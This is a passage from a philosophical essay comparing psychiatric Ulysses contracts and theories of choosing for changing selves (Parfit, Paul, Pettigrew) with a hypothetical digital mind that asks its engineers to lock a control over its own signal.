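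The digital mind's engineers could face the same dilemma. Suppose its goals have changed, its judgement is sound, and it asks them to unlock the control. If it is still the mind that asked for the lock, it seems entitled to withdraw the request. If it is a different mind, the earlier one seems to have had no right to restrain it. The engineers may still have good reasons to refuse, such as patients waiting for the research, but those reasons come from other people's interests, not from the mind's earlier wish.

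### When psychiatrists can overrule a patient

Psychiatric Ulysses contracts, also called self-binding directives, mostly deal with clouded judgement. People with a severe episodic illness, such as bipolar disorder, can use one to agree in advance to treatment that they expect to refuse. *Opportunities and risks of self-binding directives*, a German study, distinguishes them from ordinary psychiatric advance directives, which a patient can write and sign alone. Both the patient and a representative of the treatment team sign a self-binding directive. It can authorise involuntary admission and treatment, and the patient can't revoke it in the circumstances it covers.

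The contracts need a rule for when they take effect. One option is to require that the patient has lost the capacity to make decisions about treatment. *Reasons for endorsing or rejecting self-binding directives in bipolar disorder* identifies this as the main difficulty, because the contract is meant to allow treatment before an episode does serious harm, and at that early stage it is hard to be sure that the patient has lost capacity. Another option is to list triggers in the contract, such as the first signs of mania or a drug user's wish to give in to a craving. *Against Ulysses contracts for patients with borderline personality disorder* points out that such contracts usually apply when the patient is most likely still legally competent.

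Supporters have promoted these contracts since the 1970s, but their legal status varies. Dutch law provides for them explicitly, as do mental health laws in some other parts of Europe, North America and Australasia. German law makes ordinary advance directives binding but has no explicit provision for self-binding ones. According to the study of bipolar disorder, there was little evidence about what patients thought of using them, despite decades of legal and ethical debate.

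A capacity rule would not give the digital mind the protection it wants. If the raised signal changed the mind's goals but left its reasoning intact, the mind would pass any test of capacity, and the engineers would have to open the control. A list of triggers would work better. The mind and its engineers could agree, for example, that it may cancel the lock at any time unless its signal has been above a certain level in the past month. If the engineers refused to cancel the lock on those grounds, they would be overruling a competent mind, which is why contracts of this kind are so controversial.

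### Choosing for a later self

Overruling a later self is easiest to justify when that self shares the goal. Andreou describes someone who wants a comfortable retirement but at each point would rather leave the saving to her future selves. A Ulysses contract that holds each self to saving seems particularly appropriate here, because every one of them would rather they all save than that none do.

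The later Russian does not share the earlier one's goal, and there is an argument on his side too. Parfit compares future selves to future generations, who "have no vote" and need others to protect their interests. He concludes that we shouldn't do to our future selves what it would be wrong to do to other people. This counts against a boy who takes up smoking and leaves his older self to suffer for it, and it could also count against a young idealist who gives away everything his older self would otherwise own.

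The philosopher L. A. Paul argues in *Transformative Experience* (2014) that we can't evaluate some experiences in advance, because we learn what they are like only by having them. These experiences, such as having a child, may also change what we care about. Paul suggests we can still choose rationally by asking whether we want to discover what the new life would be like. The digital mind has never lived with its signal turned up, so on this view it may be unable to judge how much a lapse would be worth to its later self. It might also reasonably decline to find out, particularly if it couldn't return afterwards.

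Richard Pettigrew, in *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), proposes that a person whose values will change should choose by a weighted average of the values of their different selves. He doesn't think that rationality dictates one correct set of weights. In the earlier example, the lock was worth 8 to the earlier self and 4 to the later one, while a lapse was worth 3 and 6. If the earlier self has weight w and the later self has the rest, the averages are

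Lock: 8w + 4(1 − w) = 4 + 4w

Lapse: 3w + 6(1 − w) = 6 − 3w

The lock is better if w is more than 2/7, or about 0.29. Now suppose the mind will spend one year with its old values and nine years with its new ones, and every year counts equally. Then w is only 0.1, and a lapse is worth more than the lock (5.7 compared with 4.4) because the mind holds its new values for longer.

This calculation assumes that the mind's values change even if the control stays locked, just as the Russian's ideals fade whatever he signs. But if the values change only because the mind turns up the signal, a working lock prevents the change. The mind will then still want to solve its problem throughout the next nine years, and the lock will be worth 8 to it the whole time. The engineers won't have to overrule a later self frustrated by the lock.

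The averages also require the two selves' values to be on a common scale. If a lapse were worth 100 to the later self, because the temptation was much stronger, the earlier self would need more than 95 per cent of the weight for the lock to have a higher average than the lapse. A mind that has turned its signal up to the maximum might well report a figure like 100. Before the engineers rely on that figure, they need some reason to think it measures how good the mind's life is, and not just how high the signal is.
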